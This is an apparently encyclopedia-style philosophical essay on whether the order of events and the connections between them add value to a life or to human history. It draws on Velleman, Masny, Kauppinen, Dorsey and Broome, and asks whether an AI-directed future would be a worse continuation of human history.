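# Whether human history has value as a story, and what AI would change

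## Why the order of events might matter to a life or a history

Philosophers of well-being disagree over how the value of a life depends on the value of its parts. On the additive view, a life's value is the sum of the values of its periods, whatever their order. Opponents hold that a life's shape, its pattern of better and worse periods over time, also affects its value. Two lives with equal sums might then differ in value because one improves and the other declines, or because one life's events are connected in a way the other's are not. Narrative value is the value a life has because of how its events connect, beyond the value of each event or period.

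Like a life, human history has better and worse periods, and its events lead to one another, so the same dispute can arise about it. If the connections between events add value to a history, a future can be better or worse for reasons that measures of health, wealth and happiness would miss. One such reason might be who brought that future about. Some of the futures that people now foresee for artificial intelligence (AI) are good by every ordinary measure, but AI systems make the discoveries and decisions on which everything else depends. The older puzzle about individual lives therefore leads to the new question of whether such a future would be a worse continuation of human history than one that humans direct.

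### Two lives with the same periods

J. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) describes two possible lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, continues through setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous midlife into a miserable old age. Every good or bad stretch in one life has an exact match in the other, so the retirement in the improving life is as happy as the childhood in the declining one.

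Suppose each life is divided into three equal periods, and each period is scored by how well things go for the person during it. The improving life scores 2, then 5, then 8, and the declining life scores 8, then 5, then 2. Both add up to 15, so on the additive view neither is better. Yet Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. Comparing two lives that contain the same periods in a different order is a permutation test. Since the periods are the same, any difference in value must come from the order or from something that goes along with it.

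The test works only if the scores already include everything that affects how well a period goes at the time. If a woman enjoys a comfortable old age more because she remembers being poor, her 8 already includes that extra enjoyment. Money or fame may also do more for someone at sixty than at twenty. Velleman points out that a defender of the additive view can accept this, because the money or fame then raises the later score more. But the defender cannot accept that an 8 at the end of a life might do more for the life as a whole than the same 8 at the beginning.

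Velleman's argument needs only the premise that a reasonable person could think the improving life is better. If well-being were additive, he argues, that thought would be a plain mistake, like supposing that a purse is worth more when the gold coins go in last. This premise gives weak support, since reasonable people do make plain mistakes. He also gives an argument about bad beginnings, which he credits to Connie Rosati. Suppose a life has three periods, each scoring between 0 and 10. If well-being is additive, someone whose first period scored 2 can finish with 22 at most, while someone who started with an 8 can reach 28 and can never fall below 8. But nobody, he says, concludes from the opening chapters of a biography that there are already limits on how well the life can turn out. A defender of the additive view may answer that there are, because a wretched childhood is a real loss that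 later happiness does not undo.

In *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), Dale Dorsey calls the claim that, very roughly, lives are better when well-being slopes upward rather than downward the "shape of a life hypothesis". Velleman's remark about what most people think is an impression, but psychologists have found something similar. According to *Hedonomics*, a survey of research on happiness, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 1993 that people prefer experiences that improve over time to ones that stay level or get worse, when the total amount or value consumed is the same. But equal consumption doesn't guarantee equal well-being. Someone who saves the best dinner for last may do so for the pleasure of looking forward to it, and that pleasure adds to their well-being.

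People also depart from simple addition when they rate whole lives. In the three studies of *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, they rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, and a terrible life that ended abruptly below the same life with some moderately bad years added. If 0 is neither good nor bad, the first rating is like preferring 8, 8 to 8, 8, 3, although 8, 8, 3 has the larger sum. The researchers concluded that people give the end of a life heavy weight. But the studies changed the length of the life, and someone who averaged the years would give the same ratings without caring about order. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people don't judge lives by adding up the years than that order affects their judgments.

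### The same test for history

Michal Masny's *The Shape of History* applies the permutation test to the whole of human history. It compares two histories of equal length, which he calls Improvement and Decline. In Improvement, humanity begins in hardship, has mixed fortune in a middle period and flourishes at the end. In Decline, it flourishes early, has the same mixed fortune in the middle and ends in hardship. The three periods are a simplification, and the changes could also happen from decade to decade or from one millennium to the next. With the scores from the two lives, Improvement is 2, 5, 8 and Decline is 8, 5, 2.

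The scores now measure more than one person's well-being. Masny assumes that the goodness of a state of affairs depends on the total well-being of the people in it and on things like equality, knowledge, beautiful works of art and biodiversity. He adds that the same people might live in both histories and fare just as well in each, but at different times. In a simple example that counts only well-being, one person stands for each period. Ana's life scores 2, Ben's 5 and Clara's 8. They live in that order in Improvement and in the reverse order in Decline.

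According to Masny, many people still have a strong intuition that Improvement is better, and that a god who had to choose between the two worlds should choose it. The common wish to have our troubles behind us and our pleasures ahead does not seem to explain this, since the intuition applies to any civilization, even one that died out long ago on another planet. Masny defends a qualified version of the view, that Improvement is typically better because declining histories tend to involve the neglect of valuable things that earlier generations made.

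People have argued about progress and decline for much longer than they have argued about this puzzle, and it is easy to mix the two up. Masny separates three questions:

1. What is the shape of history?
2. What explains that shape?
3. Does the shape matter in itself?

Writers have disagreed about whether history has a shape of progress or decline. Kant held that the human race had always progressed and would continue to, and the economist Max Roser points to two centuries of gains against extreme poverty and child mortality. The Greek poet Hesiod, however, looked back to a golden race that lived far from toil. Pessimism is also common now. In a 2016 YouGov survey, 81 percent of respondents in France and 65 percent in the United States thought the world was getting worse. Augustine explained history's shape by a divine plan and Hegel by a drive toward freedom, while others have pointed to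 technology that develops largely under its own momentum.

Believing in progress or decline doesn't settle whether the shape of history matters in itself. Someone who is sure that the world is getting better can still think the order of its periods adds no value, and welcome progress only because good periods increase the total. Someone who believes in decline might regret both the hardship and the downward course itself. Similarly, a person could know everything that AI systems will do, and why, and still not know whether the systems' part in human history had made it worse.

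### Value for someone and impersonal value

When Velleman calls the improving life better, he means better for the person who lives it. He distinguishes this from a life being praiseworthy, beautiful or significant. The improving life need not make a better story, since a miserable life might make a great novel.

The judgment about a history cannot be quite the same kind as the judgment about a life. Improvement is no better for Ana, Ben or Clara, since Ana has a bad life in either history, Clara has a good one, and Ben does no better in Improvement. If Improvement is still the better history, it must be better because of something other than the welfare of anyone in it.

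Masny answers that Improvement is impersonally better, meaning that it makes the world better whether or not it is better for anyone. The loss of a beetle species that no human ever saw, for example, might make the world worse without making anyone worse off. Many philosophers find the idea of impersonal value natural, and others find it suspect. Those who think that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone must either give up the intuition about Improvement or identify whom it is better for, and the obvious candidate is humanity as a whole.

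Carrying narrative value over from lives to histories is doubtful, and Velleman's discussion of animals suggests why. He assumes that a cow cannot conceive of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care whether its good days come early or late. He concludes that a cow can be better off at one moment than at another, but that no sequence of moments can be better for it than any other. If the same condition applied to humanity, its history could go well or badly for it only if humanity could care about that history as a whole, in some sense beyond the caring of individual people. Masny notes a related objection, that a history lacks the clear subject that a life has. Someone may therefore accept everything Velleman claims about lives without extending it to histories.

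Guy Kahane points out in *History and Persons* that even minor changes in the past would have altered the whole sequence of later births. If one ancient harvest had failed, different couples would have had different children, and before long the world would have had a different set of people. Most people who live late in one history would never have existed in the other, so it is hard to say that either history is better for them. Masny's example avoids this difficulty by placing the same people in both histories, but the difficulty remains when we compare actual futures, with or without AI systems in charge.

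### Subject, character and author

Describing history as a story gives people roles in it. The subject of a story is the one whose story it is, and for whom it can go well or badly. A character takes part in the events, and an author directs them. One person need not have all three roles. A conscript who marches wherever his officers send him is the subject of his own life and a character in a war, but he directs very little of either.

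Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition*, denied that real stories have authors. People begin their life stories by speaking and acting among others, and each is the subject of the story in two senses, as its "actor and sufferer". But the others have wills and plans of their own, so action almost never achieves its purpose, and nobody can claim the outcome as their own work. History, on her account, has many actors but no author, and mankind is an abstraction that can never act. She thought that Providence, the invisible hand and the "world spirit" were invented to supply the missing author.

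If Arendt is right, humanity cannot lose the authorship of its history to AI, because it never had it. But a weaker kind of authorship is compatible with her argument. People have made decisions and discoveries that settled much of what came later, even when the results surprised them. Farmers domesticated wheat without foreseeing cities, and governments set out to eradicate smallpox and succeeded. AI systems might take over this weaker kind of authorship.

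### A history that AI directs

In an AI-directed history, the decisions and achievements that settle the course of civilization come from AI systems rather than humans, even if humans fare well. In such a future, the people of a town three centuries from now might be healthy and safe, live long, raise children, play in orchestras and argue about where to put the new bridge. AI systems would run the laboratories, plan the economy, settle disputes between states and decide when to send ships to other stars. When an unfamiliar virus appeared, an AI system would design a vaccine, and the townspeople would hear about the disease and the vaccine on the same evening. A woman who likes chemistry might do experiments in her shed and sometimes get a result that surprised her, though AI systems could have predicted it. Nobody would forbid her anything, but nothing she or her neighbors did would affect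 what civilization becomes.

For Arendt, the subject of a story both acts in it and undergoes what happens. These people are still subjects of their history in the second sense, because its goods and ills still happen to them, but they hardly act in it any more.

The permutation test does not help us compare two histories that both run 2, 5, 8, one in which human beings bring about the final 8 and one in which AI systems do, because the order is the same in both. Anyone who thinks that an upward trend is good in itself, and that nothing else about a history's course matters, will value the two equally. Someone who thinks that value lies in the connections between events may see a large difference, because in the first history the last period grows out of what people did earlier, while in the second it owes much less to them.

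If human discovery is good in itself, a defender of the additive view can say that the last period under AI lacks a good it might have had. That period deserves perhaps a 7, so the history adds up to 14 instead of 15. The AI-directed history would then be worse, even without counting narrative value. The feeling that the townspeople have lost something is therefore not yet evidence for narrative value, because the loss may already be included in the score for their period.

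### Where the views part

People disagree about whether the order of events and the connections between them add any value at all. Those who think they do, at least within a life, must still decide whether the same is true of a history. That depends on whether narrative value needs a subject and, if it does, whether humanity can be one. People also disagree about whether humanity must direct its own story for the story to be a good one. It is not obvious that it must, since plenty of people have good lives even though luck or their parents settled much of what happened to them. If AI systems saved humanity from a disaster, the rescue might spoil the story, as an ending brought in from outside spoils a play, unless AI systems count as part of the plot because people built them.

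A further question is how much the order of events matters. A history that scores 9, 6, 3 is a story of decline, but it adds up to 18, while Improvement (2, 5, 8) adds up to 15. If Clara, Ben and Ana live in the declining history in that order, each of them is one point better off than in Improvement. Anyone who still prefers Improvement must accept that a better story can be worth having even when it is worse for everyone who lives in it.

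## The narrative account of a good life

Philosophers who think the shape of a life affects its value disagree about why. On the narrative account, shape matters because of relations between events, such as effort that leads to success or a mistake that teaches a lesson. People who spend years building something usually end up better off than they began, but on this account the work adds value to their lives, not the upward trend.

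Two rival explanations leave out such relations and depend only on how well each period went and when it came.

### Later goods and upward trends

Masny traces the recent debate to Michael Slote's *Goods and Virtues* (1983), which compares two politicians. One spends his early career out of power, gains office late, does great good with it and dies still at work at a decent old age. The other holds the same office in his youth and also does much good, but he loses power while still young and never regains it. Slote thinks our immediate reaction is to call the late starter more fortunate. His explanation, the location account, is that goods that come later in life contribute more to how good the life is, apart from anything else their timing leads to.

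For example, suppose we multiply a person's score by 0.9 in the first third of life, by 1 in the second and by 1.1 in the last. A life that scores 2, 5 and 8 then totals 15.6, while one that scores 8, 5 and 2 totals 14.4. The life's value is still a sum, but how much each good adds now depends on when it occurs.

Frances Kamm (2003), in *Rescuing Ivan Ilych*, defends the pattern account, on which an upward trend is good in itself. She holds that it is better to start badly and improve than to start well and decline, even when the two lives contain the same goods and bads and the bads do not help to cause the goods. Her example, which Masny quotes, is someone who wins the lottery after a bad marriage. Kamm prefers this to the reverse order, although the marriage did not lead to the win and the win does not repair the marriage. One reason she considers is that a decline shows how vulnerable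 a person is, whereas in a life that ends at its high point, only death ends the good.

Joshua Glasgow defends the same account with an example of loss. Suppose Dora loses someone she loves. The loss is bad for her, and so is the long sadness that follows. Glasgow thinks it is also bad for her that her well-being has dropped so far, because it is bad to be worse off than you used to be.

Dorsey argues against both accounts with cases where the order of events is the only important thing that changes. In one, a man enjoys a football game with a friend on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and recovers slightly on Sunday. In the reverse case, he drank too much on Thursday, so Friday is awful, Saturday is slightly better, and on Sunday he enjoys a game with his friend. Defenders of the location and pattern accounts should prefer the second weekend, because it improves from Friday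 to Sunday while the first gets worse. Glasgow does prefer it, but Dorsey sees very little difference between the two.

The weekends are weak evidence, since a real difference in value over three days might be too small to notice. Another of Dorsey's cases avoids that problem because the trend lasts a lifetime. Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains, with no other goods. Twice a year a computer turns the pleasure up a little for one and down a little for the other, and both end up with the same total. It is still hard to believe that the order matters. A defender of the pattern account could answer that only trends in weightier goods than pleasure have value, but would then have to explain why.

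### Why moments may not add up

Velleman wrote *Well-Being and Time* partly to give a better explanation of Slote's example. He imagines that one of the politicians knows nothing about his own life, not even his age, and must choose whether his ten years of success come in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman expects him not to care much, but to have a clear preference once he learns that the later decade would complete a slow rise and the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall. Timing alone therefore doesn't explain our reaction to the two careers.

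The trend doesn't fully explain it either. Suppose the politician's hard years end when he either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires young, and his well-being rises by the same amount in both cases. The election rewards his struggles and shows that they were a good investment, while the lottery makes them unnecessary. Velleman concludes that a good event's contribution to the value of a life depends on its meaning, or its place in the story, and that the trend determines only part of this meaning. He can therefore agree with Kamm that a rise through luck is better than a fall, and add that a rise through effort is better still.

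In his main example, Velleman compares a person who learns from a misfortune with someone who suffers an equal misfortune and later learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. Both are equally badly off at the time and equally well off later. If the value of a life were a sum, it would make no difference where the lesson came from, and a person whose friends urged her to learn from a tragedy could reasonably reply that she would rather read a book. Most of us think she would be missing something, and Velleman asks what.

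One answer is that the misfortune becomes useful as a means to the lesson. But the value of a means does not add to the value of its end. If it did, we would have a reason to reach every goal by the longest possible route, because each step would add value. Avoiding the same mistake next time does not explain why the lesson matters either, since people value learning from mistakes they will never have the chance to repeat, and from illnesses and freak accidents that were nobody's mistake.

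Velleman's own answer is that learning from the misfortune changes its place in the story of her life. It hurt just as much at the time, but it is no longer a total loss. A later gain offsets the misfortune for the reader of the encyclopedia, but redeems it for the person who learned from it, so that it no longer counts against her life in the same way.

Velleman makes the same point about marriage. In one life, ten troubled years end in divorce and an immediate, happy remarriage. In the other, ten equally hard years lead to equal happiness with the same partner. He thinks the second life may be better. An obvious objection is that it simply contains fewer frustrated desires, since you always wanted the first marriage to work. So he supposes that throughout those ten years you wanted just as strongly to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now satisfies one old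 desire and frustrates another, yet he still prefers the one in which the marriage recovers. You worked for that marriage but only wished for a new partner, and he thinks it matters that your effort did not go to waste.

Velleman also has a more theoretical explanation of why the scores of separate moments need not add up. Two things together are often worth more or less than the sum of their values apart. A second egg roll is worth less than the first, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the two separately. Aspects of welfare can also affect one another's value. A million dollars may do far more for a woman if she is well than if she cannot leave her bed. When we judge how well off she is financially, we leave out her health, so we cannot add a score for money to a score for health to get her overall welfare. Similarly, when we judge how well off she is this year, we leave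 out every other year, so adding up such judgments misses any effect the years have on one another's value. This argument shows only that a sum of moments could go wrong, and examples like the misfortune and the marriage are needed to show that it does.

Velleman thinks that judgments about a moment and judgments about a whole life can both be true judgments of welfare, because people live from moment to moment and also think about their lives as a whole. A person therefore has an interest in being well off now and a separate interest in having a good life, and the two can conflict. He thinks someone near death may reasonably be willing to die even with a few good weeks left, or unwilling even with only hardship left, depending on which would be the better end to their life.

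Velleman calls a good life story a second-order good, meaning one that consists in a fact about other goods. Some people think a fair distribution of wealth is a good of this kind, with a value beyond that of the wealth distributed. If fairness depended only on the size of the shares, you could judge it from a list of amounts. If it depends on who deserves what, you also need to know what people did. Velleman thinks the value of a life is like fairness based on desert, so you cannot work it out from a list of good and bad years, even one in chronological order.

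Velleman disagrees with Slote here in a way that affects practical choices. With the invented weights above, raising the first score of the declining life from 8 to 9.5 brings its total to 15.75, slightly more than the improving life's 15.6. On the location account, therefore, enough happiness in childhood makes up for a disastrous old age. Velleman suggests that for some turns in a life, no amount of happiness at other times would be enough. His examples do not establish this. They suggest at most that two lives with equal sums can differ in value, and additional happiness could still make up for that difference.

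### Improvement as a sign

Velleman doesn't claim that an improving life is always better, and he thinks other preferences can be reasonable, such as preferring a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment. Improving lives tend to contain more of the relations he values, because rewards come after the effort that earned them and lessons come after the misfortunes that taught them. So an improving life will typically be better than a declining one, but a life could also improve by pure luck, or reach its greatest success early and decline gently afterwards.

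Dorsey builds his own version of the account, the Relational View, on this point. He holds that the shape of a life is valuable as a sign, because an upward trend suggests that the life's events stand in valuable relations to one another. He also thinks that Velleman doesn't explain which stories are good ones, and he proposes that the important relations are those that tie events into a long-term project. For example, the project of becoming a world-class tennis player connects taking up the game, practicing, entering tournaments and perhaps winning them. If the project succeeds, each of these events contributes more to the life than it would have alone.

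Dorsey illustrates how imperfect the sign is by comparing two American sportsmen. Jack McKeon managed baseball teams for decades with moderate success, then led the Florida Marlins to a World Series title in 2003, when he was in his seventies. John Riggins, the main ball carrier for Washington's football team, made a famous touchdown run in the Super Bowl at about thirty-three, then retired and went into broadcasting. Dorsey assumes that McKeon's life improved over time and Riggins's declined. He doesn't see this as a reason to prefer McKeon's life, since both men succeeded in something worth doing, and football players succeed young.

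On Dorsey's view, when a good occurs does not in itself affect how much it contributes to a life. He also points out that the narrative account might be compatible with adding up the value of each moment. Velleman assumes that relations between events cannot affect how well off a person is at each moment. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that a day's training does an athlete more good on that day if it later leads to success. The values of the moments can then be added, although nobody could know them at the time.

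### Merited success

Antti Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, takes this route and also tries to say exactly what makes a life story good for the person who lives it. He thinks stories are about agents who make plans and pursue them over time. A comet strike, a change of climate and the end of the dinosaurs form a chain of causes, but they aren't a story in his sense because nobody in the chain is trying to achieve anything. He also thinks a story can have value even if nobody tells it, since the value lies in the relations between the events. So he can agree with Galen Strawson, a critic of narrative views, that people who never think of their lives as stories can live perfectly well.

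His formula gives the narrative value, NV, of a single event *e*:

NV(*e*) = contribution of *e* to the agent's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the agent deserves success

The narrative value of a whole life is the sum of the narrative values of its events from birth to death.

An event can contribute positively or negatively to a person's goal. For someone who wants to save the mountain gorillas of the Congo, a successful fundraiser helps and a tropical disease sets the goal back. An event can also contribute to a goal that the person adopts only later. An alcoholic's worst months, for example, may lead him to see that his family matters more than drink. The value of the goal also matters. A long and successful struggle to count blades of grass adds little to a life story because the goal is pointless.

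Kauppinen holds that people deserve success to the degree that they exercise the capacities that make them agents, such as intelligence and self-control, which is different from moral merit. He prefers this measure to effort because effort is often stupid. In one of his examples, a farmer works day and night on a rice paddy while a neighbor does hardly anything on another. When rain saves both crops, it means more to the farmer who worked. If ducks happened to spread the neighbor's seed and someone else's cows fertilized it, the harvest adds little to the neighbor's story. Because the three factors multiply, desert also makes failure worse. If a meteor hits a mathematician's house just before she solves a problem, the damage to her story is greater the more of her ability she has put into the work.

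An example with invented numbers shows how the formula separates earned wealth from won wealth. Hana and Leo each want enough money to buy the house their parents rent, a goal worth 6. Each learns to bake and opens a bakery. Hana's succeeds. Learning the trade contributes 0.3 to her goal, opening the shop another 0.3, and a contract with a hotel the remaining 0.4. She deserves success to a degree of 0.9, so the narrative values of the three events are 1.62, 1.62 and 2.16, for a total of 5.4. Leo's bakery fails, so neither his training nor his shop contributes anything. Then he wins the lottery. The ticket contributes 1, the whole of what he needs, but he deserves his success only to a degree of 0.1 because it depended so little on what he did. His total is 0.6.

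Suppose that, apart from narrative value, Hana and Leo both score 2, 5 and 8 over the three periods of their lives. Neither the location account nor the pattern account gives a reason to prefer one life to the other, since the scores and their order are the same. If narrative value can go on the same scale as the other scores, Kauppinen's formula puts Hana's life at 20.4 and Leo's at 15.6.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1. Leo worked as hard as Hana, so it is fair to ask why the lottery should not mean more to him, as the rain did to the farmer who worked. Kauppinen answers that the more a success depends on luck, the less the person deserves it. But he also thinks that someone who repeatedly fails through no fault of his own, and finally succeeds as a cook, may deserve that success more because of the earlier failures. If Leo's failed bakery raises his desert to 0.4 in this way, his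 narrative value rises to 2.4. Hana's life still ranks higher, but by less.

The contributions in the example are shares of a whole, so they add up to 1. If every helpful event counted in full, Hana could have improved her life story by taking more steps to reach the same house, which is the result Velleman warned against. Kauppinen gives no rule for measuring contributions. He admits that no algorithm can assign numbers to any of the factors and that the formula is only an aid to comparing lives. He also admits that there are almost certainly other factors, such as how central a goal is to the person.

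Velleman thinks later events can change what a hard year contributes to a life, but not how well off the person was during it. Kauppinen thinks they can change both. He argues, borrowing from Jeff McMahan, that Velleman already accepts that a later event can change the value of a long stretch of life, and that a moment is just a shorter stretch.

Kauppinen imagines a version of Martin Luther King who decides in 1966 to cash in on his achievements. This King sells his name to advertisers and opens a theme park with separate facilities for black and white visitors, which does much to undermine the gains of the civil rights movement. His last three years are fairly happy, and perhaps easier than the real King's. But his later conduct undoes part of what his earlier work achieved, so that work contributes less to a goal of great value. Kauppinen therefore thinks that his life as a whole is worse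 for him than the real King's life was for the real King.

### A life as a quest

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which Velleman cites as an earlier source of the idea, makes the larger claim that a human life has the unity of a narrative. Lia Mela (2025) points out that this claim belongs to MacIntyre's theory of virtue, where he introduces it between the concepts of a practice and a tradition. Mela (2011) explains in *MacIntyre on Personal Identity* that he draws on a medieval picture of the human being as someone on a journey. In his account, a life is held together by the unity of a character on a quest, which centers on the question of what a good life is. The account is therefore partly about what makes a person the same self over time, whereas Velleman and Kauppinen ask only what makes a life go better for the person who lives it.

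Kauppinen rejects part of this picture. He argues that a life does not have a beginning, middle and end as a tragedy does, since childhood is not a complication and old age is not a resolution. A life is a chain of chapters, and it makes progress when earlier chapters help later ones, even if no single goal runs through them all. In a later reply to Amy Berg, who denies that narrative connections are good for us, Kauppinen agrees with her that the best lives do not revolve around one project. He thinks they contain varied projects that support one another. A teacher who sings in a choir can have a good life story in this sense if, for instance, the choir gives her the confidence to run a school. If a life does not need a single quest, perhaps something larger, such as human history, does not need one either, and it would be even less likely to have one.

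In a passage that *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (2020) reproduces, MacIntyre also writes that people are at most co-authors of their own stories, and sometimes not even that. He adds that one person can be a character in several narratives at once, some of them inside others, and that a story that seemed to make sense can turn into a series of unintelligible episodes, as happens to K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Arendt, by contrast, thought the story of a life has no author at all. On MacIntyre's view, a woman who wants to be a surgeon partly writes her own story by studying for the examinations, but other people built the medical school and may start a war that closes it.

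Kauppinen's formula leaves room for other people's contributions, because a person can deserve a success to a greater or lesser degree. If the school stays open and the woman becomes a surgeon, her success can be largely merited even though she needed teachers, patients and peace. It would lose most of its narrative value only if other people, or luck, did nearly everything. He adds that human lives would have little narrative value if people merely drifted through events and could not earn anything.

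### What a longer story would need

The account could apply to something larger than a single life only if that thing had the features that give a life its narrative value. For example, a grandmother might clear the stones from her family's hillside before she dies. Her son then builds terraces, and her granddaughter plants olive trees and brings in the first harvest. We would naturally call this a good story, and each part of the account raises a question about it.

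A life story is good for someone, so for the family's story to have the same kind of value, it must also be good for someone. Velleman's condition is that this subject must be able to care about the whole sequence of events, which the cow cannot do. The granddaughter can care about all three generations, but it is less clear that the family can, as something distinct from its members. The same question is harder to answer for humanity.

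The subject must also have goals. The grandmother may have wanted olives, or only grass for her goats. On Kauppinen's formula, her work could count towards the harvest even if she never thought of olives, because an event can contribute to goals that an agent adopts later. But he is describing one agent whose goals change, whereas here the goal of feeding goats and the goal of growing olives belong to different people.

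The same difficulty affects effort and merit. If the family is one agent, it earned its harvest by clearing the stones and building the terraces. If the family is only three people, the grandmother's labor does not show that the granddaughter deserves anything, and the harvest may be closer to a windfall for her.

Finally, the events must be connected. The trees grow on terraces that the son could build only because his mother had cleared the ground. If the granddaughter had instead inherited a flat field from a stranger, the family might have been just as poor at first and just as comfortable two generations later, but the comfort would not have come from the earlier work on the hillside.

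We can find narrative value here without treating the family as a subject. Velleman thinks that a person's life story may continue after death, and Kauppinen holds that if a person's goal is reached after her death, her life was better during the years she worked towards it. If the grandmother wanted olives, the harvest shows that her years on the hillside were not wasted, and it improves her life. The story of the hillside then adds value to three lives, and we need not suppose that it also adds value to the family itself.

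Kauppinen does consider a case, which he credits to Elizabeth Harman, in which the story of a group seems to matter. One gay man's society changes from excluding him to accepting him, and his life goes from fear to joy. Another gay man lives through the opposite change. Most people would prefer the first life, but neither man did anything to bring about the change, so their own efforts can't explain the preference. Kauppinen suggests, in what he calls a speculation, that the first man's lifetime is a period of success for the gay community as a whole and the second man's a period of failure, and that people who identify with a group share in how its story goes, whatever their own part in it. This explanation requires a community that can struggle and succeed. Kamm could explain the preference without one, because the first life gets better and the second gets worse.

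## The case that the order of events adds no value

Most people who compare Velleman's two lives, or Masny's two histories, seem to prefer the one that improves. A defender of the additive view has to say either that this preference is mistaken or that something other than order explains it.

### Adding up the periods

If a history has *n* periods, and *v*ₜ is the value of period *t*, then on the additive view:

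value of the history = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

A sum is the same in any order, so Improvement (2, 5, 8) and Decline (8, 5, 2) must be equally good. The same formula gives the value of a life if the periods are its stages.

The best-known defense of the formula for lives is John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004). Cullity (2005) explains in a review of the book that Broome sets zero at the level where it would be neither better nor worse for someone to go on living, so any further period above zero adds to the value of the life.

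The formula assumes separability. In *The value of living longer*, Broome defines times as separable if we can value each time without looking at any other, and if those values together are all we need to value the whole. The narrative account conflicts with the second condition. Velleman's person who learns from a misfortune and his reader of the encyclopedia have the same score at every time, yet Velleman thinks one life may be better.

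The pattern account can meet both conditions, because anyone who sees the scores 2, 5 and 8 in order can see that they rise. To rule it out, a defender of the additive view needs the stronger assumption that the ranking of any group of periods never depends on the other periods. Suppose, in the spirit of Glasgow's view, that every fall in well-being reduces a life's total by half the size of the fall, and compare a life that begins 5, 5 with one that begins 3, 8. If the last period scores 8, neither life has a fall, and the one that begins 3, 8 is better by 19 to 18. If the last period scores 2, the life that begins 3, 8 loses 3 points for its fall and totals 10, while the one that begins 5, 5 loses 1.5 and totals 10.5. Which beginning is better therefore depends on how the life ends, even if the ending changes nothing about what the earlier periods were like. Defenders of the additive view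 find this hard to believe, but defenders of the pattern account accept it.

The location account passes even this stronger test because it gives each period a fixed weight, so the defender must add that a good counts the same whenever it comes. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, finds this principle in both Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. The defender also needs it to make sense to add the scores. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether any similar operation exists for well-being.

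Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, recommends treating a life's value as the sum of the well-being in its periods, as a default we should keep until someone gives a good reason to depart from it. The sum is simple and neutral, and health economists have long added up years of life adjusted for their quality. But Broome doesn't claim to have proved that it is correct. He lists several rivals, including formulas that favor improvement, a good ending, a high peak or an even life, and he knows of few theoretical arguments for choosing among them. He also finds the arguments for adding up the periods of a life much less convincing than those for adding up the well-being of different people. Anyone who finds Velleman's examples convincing already has a reason to depart from the default.

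### Adding up lives instead

A better argument for treating Improvement and Decline as equal assumes nothing about the shape of a life. It begins with Broome's rejection of the period-by-period method for whole populations.

Broome imagines two populations in which exactly two people are alive at any time, all of them equally well off throughout their lives. In one population, people live twice as long as in the other. The populations are the same at every moment, so if we value each moment separately and combine the results, they must be equally good. Broome thinks this is wrong, because it is better for people to live longer. We can take the length of a life into account only by considering a stretch of time as a whole.

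He thinks it more plausible to value each person's whole life and then combine those values. Ana, Ben and Clara live equally good lives in Improvement and in Decline, so if the value of a history depends only on the values of the lives in it, the two histories are equally good. Someone can therefore agree with Velleman that a person's life can be better because of its story and still deny that the order of historical periods matters.

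Masny can resist Broome's argument by appealing to impersonal value. Broome sets aside the value of nature, human cultures and perhaps the human species itself, and says we can take these into account separately. His argument therefore shows only that the order of periods can't matter by affecting how good people's lives are.

*Aggregation and the structure of value* (2025) derives the additive view, for both times and people, from two principles and some standard assumptions. The first principle is that the way lives line up in time does not matter in itself. Anyone who prefers Improvement in Masny's simple example must reject this principle, because the two histories differ only in when the three people live. The second is, roughly, that one world is better than another only if it is better within some period. A defender of narrative value might reject this principle by arguing that a connection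 between two periods can add value without making either period better.

### Hope, dread and the wish for better things to come

Anyone who thinks the order of events adds no value still has to explain why Improvement seems better to so many people. One explanation is that we don't imagine the periods as equal. A student in a cold flat who expects to become a doctor is usually better off than a pensioner in an identical flat who expects nothing to change, because the student has hope. The early years of an improving life often contain hope, and the good years of a declining life may contain dread. Even when we are told that the scores already include these feelings, we may picture the hopeful student and count her hope twice.

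Memory complicates this explanation. The pensioner may remember a happy youth with pleasure, while the student may have only a miserable childhood to look back on. The explanation works only if hope and dread usually matter more than good and bad memories, and for some people they don't.

The defender can also point to Dorsey's pleasure machines. If the people attached to them have no hope, that would explain why it is hard to care whether their pleasure rises or falls. But the narrative account explains this equally well, because the machines leave no room for effort or learning from mistakes.

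Another explanation is that people want their pains behind them and their pleasures ahead. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a patient who wakes in a hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Parfit would hope he had the ten hours yesterday, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain. That hope can't be a judgment about which life is better as a whole. When we compare an improving life with a declining one, we may imagine ourselves partway through each and prefer the life whose good years are still to come.

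Bias toward the future explains preferences about our own lives better than preferences about history. Parfit noticed that the bias is much weaker when the suffering belongs to someone else. He would not be greatly relieved to learn that his mother, who was far away, had already been through her pain. Masny makes a similar point about long-dead civilizations on other planets, since nobody hopes that their good centuries are still ahead.

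### Hedonism and Velleman's examples

Fred Feldman argues in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) that objections about the shape of a life do not refute hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain alone make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. By pleasure he means attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something rather than having a pleasant sensation. Course notes from MIT give the usual measure of the amount of pleasure as its intensity multiplied by its duration.

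A hedonist can answer Velleman's example of the two marriages. Velleman supposes that the person who leaves a troubled marriage after ten years regards those years as a dead loss, while the person who saves the marriage regards them as the foundation of later happiness. But regretting those years is itself a pain, and being pleased about them is a pleasure. The two lives may therefore differ in pleasure and pain, so the example doesn't show that anything else matters.

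Velleman can answer by making the total pleasure in the two lives equal. Perhaps the person who divorced takes extra pleasure in gardening that exactly makes up for the regret. A hedonist must then say the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Anyone who still prefers the saved marriage has to reject hedonism or decide that the preference comes from something else, such as admiration.

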